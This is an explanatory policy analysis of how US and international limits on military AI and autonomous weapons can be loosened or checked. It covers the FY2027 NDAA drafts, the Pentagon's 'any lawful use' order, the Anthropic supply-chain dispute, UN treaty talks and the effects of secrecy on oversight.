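Holding one person responsible also carries a risk, because the easiest person to blame is often the operator, who had the least power to prevent the strike. A fair inquiry would ask what each person could have known and changed at the time, and would look hardest at whoever allowed the drone to fly over villages when it had never been tested around civilian traffic. If the records don't show who that was, the minister should have to explain why the army fielded the drone without keeping such records.

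## Who can change these rules, and who can check them?

After the strike on the school, the army in the invented case could ban its drone from every village. How long the ban lasted would depend on where officials had written it down. A commander could cancel a line in the mission orders within the hour, but a government would need other governments to agree before it could change a treaty.

### Which limits are easiest to loosen?

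American limits on military AI can take at least five forms. The times in the table are typical, and an emergency could shorten most of them.

| Form of limit | Who can loosen it | How quickly | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | The president or defence secretary, or the commander who added the restriction | Hours | The forces involved, and the public years later or never |
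| Pentagon directive | The Pentagon's leaders | Months, though a waiver for one weapon can be faster | The congressional defence committees within 30 days, and usually the public |
| Contract with a supplier | The Pentagon and the company together, or the Pentagon alone if it changes supplier | Weeks or months | Often only the two parties |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Usually months | Everyone, apart from any classified annex |
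| Treaty | A government that leaves it | Often six months or a year after giving notice | Everyone |

Rules of engagement can change quickly in wartime. Israel's military dropped its daily limit on how many civilians it could endanger after two days. The New York Times described the decision more than a year later.

A treaty is much harder to abandon during a war. Under the 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons, a state that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound for a year. If it is fighting a war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Governments can still leave treaties in peacetime, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did with the ban on anti-personnel mines. They had to announce it six months ahead, which gave their critics time to object.

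Limits that are hard to loosen are also hard to correct. A law requiring every drone to have a manual override might rule out a safer design that nobody had thought of when the law was written. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of how Congress uses its annual defence bill to regulate AI, suggests that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after a year or two. Congress would then have to review them. But if Congress couldn't agree on a replacement, the limits would lapse without anyone voting to remove them.

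A document that is hard to amend may still contain a limit that is easy to change. Congress could write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, and each new defence secretary could then decide what was appropriate without any change to the law.

### What has the Pentagon changed on its own authority?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today, the order implied a review of the department's earlier restraints. In his AI strategy memo of the same date, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a system may not reliably do what people want.

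"Any lawful use" is a loose limit because American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directives and rules of engagement would still apply, but the Pentagon can change them without asking a supplier. The order therefore moves the power to restrict a model from a contract, which the Pentagon and the supplier must both agree to change, to rules that the Pentagon alone controls.

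It also makes the Pentagon's lawyers more important, since they advise on what is lawful. Hegseth had dismissed several of the most senior ones in February 2025. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the armed services' top lawyers, but this didn't stop him from replacing them. Their successors may be just as capable, but they know their predecessors were dismissed, and nobody can count the objections they decide not to raise. Dismissals have also hurt relations with Congress. Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that some lawmakers consider the firing of top military leaders politically motivated.

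An administration can weaken a limit without rewriting it by cutting the staff who would notice a breach. Congress wrote a centre for civilian protection into law in 2022, yet Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the proposed budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. In February the office was overseeing only 15 programmes on one fast procurement route, and it would oversee about five if its coverage fell in proportion to its budget. The testing rules would not change, but the armed services would more often judge their own tests.

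There is a reasonable case for some of these cuts, since several offices may examine the same weapon and a slow review can leave troops without a defence they need. But a government trying to remove duplication would normally show which other office was doing the work, and a one-person team can't do much of that work.

### Can Hegseth create a new command without Congress?

Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the army or navy has to train people and buy equipment. A new unified combatant command needs a statute. However, Vincent reports that under the planning memo of 30 November, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

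Hegseth could probably assemble much of the organisation by lending it staff and powers that other parts of the Pentagon already hold, but he couldn't give it powers that nobody in the Pentagon has. The Senate would also have some influence, because it must confirm four-star commanders. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Before they vote, senators could ask the nominee who will test the command's weapons.

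Congress had been considering a similar command since June. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes its bill as "permitting" one, while Arms Control Today read the draft as requiring one. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the military needed some centralisation because warfare was changing so quickly. Another said the command would get "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities".

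A command that runs every kind of drone concentrates expertise and may recognise a fault that one brigade would blame on bad luck. But the same general might also request a weapon, help to buy it, test it and send it into battle. Independent testers and the three officials who conduct senior review would then matter more, because fewer people inside the command would have a reason to object.

### What would Congress write into law?

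Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, so lawmakers use it for rules that might never pass separately. For autonomous weapons, they have until now mostly used it to require reports from the Pentagon. In the bill for fiscal year 2027, both chambers tried to influence the rules for these weapons.

None of those provisions was law in early December 2026. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not got past committee by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote to open debate failed in July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December, according to Smith's *HASC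 Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but both chambers still had to vote on it. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final rules on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the drafts.

The Senate committee's draft would put the Pentagon's standard of human judgment into law and specify some of its requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also make the existing review process a legal requirement, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip a review.

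The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technologies rather than stop them. Democratic leaders wrote the text, and Republicans accepted it.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed parts of the draft to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. His own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, shows how difficult such rules are to write. It would require supervision, a way to intervene and a manual fail-safe only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

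Without those qualifications, the bill would outlaw some useful weapons, because nobody can take manual control of a drone while the enemy is jamming its radio. But the qualifications also mean that its requirements are weakest for the weapons that are hardest for people to control. A company that built a drone with no radio could argue that supervision wasn't appropriate for its design. Congress could prevent this by requiring other limits instead, such as a smaller search area or a shorter flight for any weapon that operators can't recall.

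Kelly's bill is stricter about testing. Any weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision would need certification from the director of the independent testing office, after testers had tried to jam and deceive it. It would have to be tested again after a significant software update or a move to new surroundings. If Congress gave the office this job and also accepted the proposed budget cut, either weapons would wait a long time for certification or certification would become a formality.

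Kelly would also set up a central record of incidents, including cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. In the school case, the army would have had to report the drone's earlier lock on a similar lorry. The Senate committee's draft also includes an incident repository, which would cover near misses.

### Is the House version weaker?

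Arms Control Today describes the House text as less detailed and more deferential to the Pentagon. The text would require the Pentagon to update its policies within a year and would list the subjects they must cover, but the defence secretary would decide their content. For example, a May subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for "realistic and combat-effective" rules on when operators can intervene. A secretary who thought intervention was rarely realistic could meet that requirement with minimal rules.

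The draft is broad, however, covering AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. It explicitly includes target development and engagement recommendations, so it would apply to the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The Pentagon would have to decide how to approve, test and audit a program like Maven, but the draft sets no particular standard for doing so. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would also have to tell the defence committees which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

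The later House committee version, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, adds a requirement for procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. This would make a named person responsible for each decision, at least during an operation, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the engineer or the officer who set the threshold.

The House subcommittee had its own plan for reporting incidents, which was stronger than Kelly's in some ways. Under it, contractors and subcontractors could report faults, and the Pentagon could not punish anyone merely for reporting in good faith. If a fault was serious enough to need a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that the fix was in place before troops kept using the system. In the school case, an engineer at the drone company could have reported the missing pictures of lorries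 without going through the managers who wanted to finish on time.

A law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's minimum requirements would be better than either draft, but it could still leave gaps. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps in civilian protection would remain despite the proposals in Congress. Kelly's bill would have created a civilian-harm office inside the Pentagon, with a say in how planners choose targets.

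The Senate committee's nuclear clause would prohibit using AI for any decision to "initiate" a nuclear launch or detonation. The committee didn't adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Because the clause covers only decisions to "initiate", software could still help choose a missile's target or warn the president of an incoming attack, as long as a person decided to launch.

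Some models could also enter service and be replaced before anyone had assessed them. The same House subcommittee wanted new AI models to be available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, but the 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues add that a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year. A writing assistant used by 40,000 clerks would clearly have to be assessed, but a targeting program used by 40 analysts might not, even though it could be far more dangerous.

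### Can a company limit what a government does?

Before Congress acted on any of this, Anthropic tried to bar the Pentagon by contract from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems.

Each side has so far won one ruling in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic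 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

If it survives, suppliers may argue for limits in public, but the Pentagon can exclude them for having the power to enforce those limits.

Supporters of private limits can point out that companies normally choose what to sell and to whom. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about when Claude makes mistakes, and no statute covered the uses it was worried about. The dispute also benefited the public by drawing attention to Directive 3000.09 and to changes the Pentagon might otherwise have made quietly. Senators introduced several bills on the subject shortly afterwards.

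Elected leaders have a serious objection to letting suppliers restrict how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons, but not a company's board. If one supplier is allowed to forbid autonomous weapons, another could refuse to let its software help defend a particular ally, and a third could drop its principles when its profits fall. Troops could also die if a company disabled a system during a battle because it disagreed with the mission.

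That last danger is different from a refusal to sell. If a manufacturer declines to make cluster bombs, the government is free to buy them elsewhere, and everyone knows the position before a war starts. But a manufacturer that could disarm bombs already on an aircraft would hold a veto over operations. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, guards against such a veto with its rule on companies switching systems off. The rule is sensible, and a government could adopt it while still accepting limits agreed in advance. The "any lawful use" policy also rules out such limits.

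Basumallik and colleagues report that NSPM-11 also gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their procurement so they can quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. This protects the Pentagon if one supplier fails. But it also means a contractual limit will hold only if every company with a good enough model insists on it, and each would gain business by dropping it.

Private limits covered less in practice than either side's arguments might suggest. Anthropic's two conditions didn't clearly cover a program like Maven, in which a person approves each strike, so they would not have protected the school in Minab. The company had also negotiated them for its own models, so they would not have applied to a rival's.

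Congress could take the decision away from both sides by putting a limit into law. The people who set the limit would then answer to voters, and a company couldn't withdraw it to win a contract. The Senate committee's draft would do part of this for weapons. Arms Control Today notes that the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

### What have governments promised one another?

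International commitments on military AI are mostly voluntary. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for governments to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but a state can abandon these commitments without having to announce it.

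The same month, the Dutch government started a parallel series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported the call to action from the first meeting, in The Hague. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The principles have become more detailed with each meeting, but the states with the most military AI have become less willing to sign them.

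Support for a treaty has grown. In September 2025, 42 states told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. By the middle of the November 2026 conference on conventional weapons, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

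The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and accounts differ on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, emphasises Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST blame both Russia and the United States. Because every state had to agree, either country could have blocked the treaty alone, even if fifty more states had supported it.

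One advantage of consensus is that a treaty accepted by all 128 members would include the main military powers. But according to the Guardian report, the convention has produced no new law on weapons for thirty years. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably bind mostly the states that already wanted one, although it could discourage companies and allies from helping states that stayed out.

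China's position leaves its forces a good deal of freedom. Its 2022 working paper for the UN expert group separated acceptable autonomous weapons from "unacceptable" ones, which would be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and teach themselves new behaviour. A drone that hunts tanks for two hours but obeys a recall order would not fit that description. Russia has argued for years that existing law is enough.

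Neither China nor Russia appears to have published a policy as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know little about who approves autonomous weapons there. American officials can reasonably worry about accepting limits that their rivals may not have, but the worry is much stronger for some limits than for others. An army that tests its drones against decoys and records their mistakes is likely to fight better, whatever its enemy does. A limit on civilian harm may keep it from attacking some targets, and the law of war already requires some of that restraint.

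### What does secrecy do to each check?

Some secrecy is necessary. If an enemy learned that a drone never attacks within 50 metres of a civilian, its tank crews would park beside houses. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to how many waivers the Pentagon granted last year or how many times a weapon selected the wrong target. Those figures would be of little use to an enemy trying to defeat a particular drone, and they would greatly help voters judge whether the rules worked.

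Congress sees more than the public does, but often can't disclose it. Kelly's bill provides for a classified briefing twice a year on the faults recorded in its incident repository. A senator who learned from a briefing that one drone kept attacking lorries could press the Pentagon privately or try to cut off funding, but might struggle to explain why to colleagues who hadn't attended. The House subcommittee preferred an unclassified annual report that could include a classified annex. This would work better as long as officials didn't put everything important in the annex.

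Lawmakers may not know whether the Pentagon has obeyed them. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to write policy on advanced AI, including safeguards to preserve human decision-making. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of the committee by the end of June, and the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce that it has been set up. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. Its report is due on 31 January 2027.

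Once a model is running on a classified network, its supplier may also be unable to see what staff ask it to do, and therefore unable to tell whether they are keeping to the contract. If the supplier kept enough access to check, it would have some of the influence that the appeals court accepted as a security risk. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check instead and report breaches to both parties.

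Judges can order a government to produce secret evidence, but they are reluctant to second-guess military judgments about security, and most victims of a strike never reach a court. Pentagon lawyers can read nearly everything, but they work for the people whose decisions they review, so their independence matters more when outsiders have less access.

Secrecy is harder to overcome for treaties because the limit may be a software setting. A drone's owner could show inspectors that it waits for an operator's approval, then turn off that requirement hours later. States could agree to keep sealed, tamper-proof logs that an inspector could open after a suspicious strike. Few armies would want to show a rival how their weapons choose targets, so such an agreement would probably start between allies.

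Governments could publish more without revealing how any weapon works. They could publish annual counts of senior reviews, refusals, waivers and reported errors, and release old rules of engagement after a fixed time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the final text of the defence bill, has a section on the availability of the testing office's annual reports. Kelly's bill would go further by requiring the office to publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons. Engineers outside the Pentagon could then judge whether the tests were hard enough, even if the results stayed secret.
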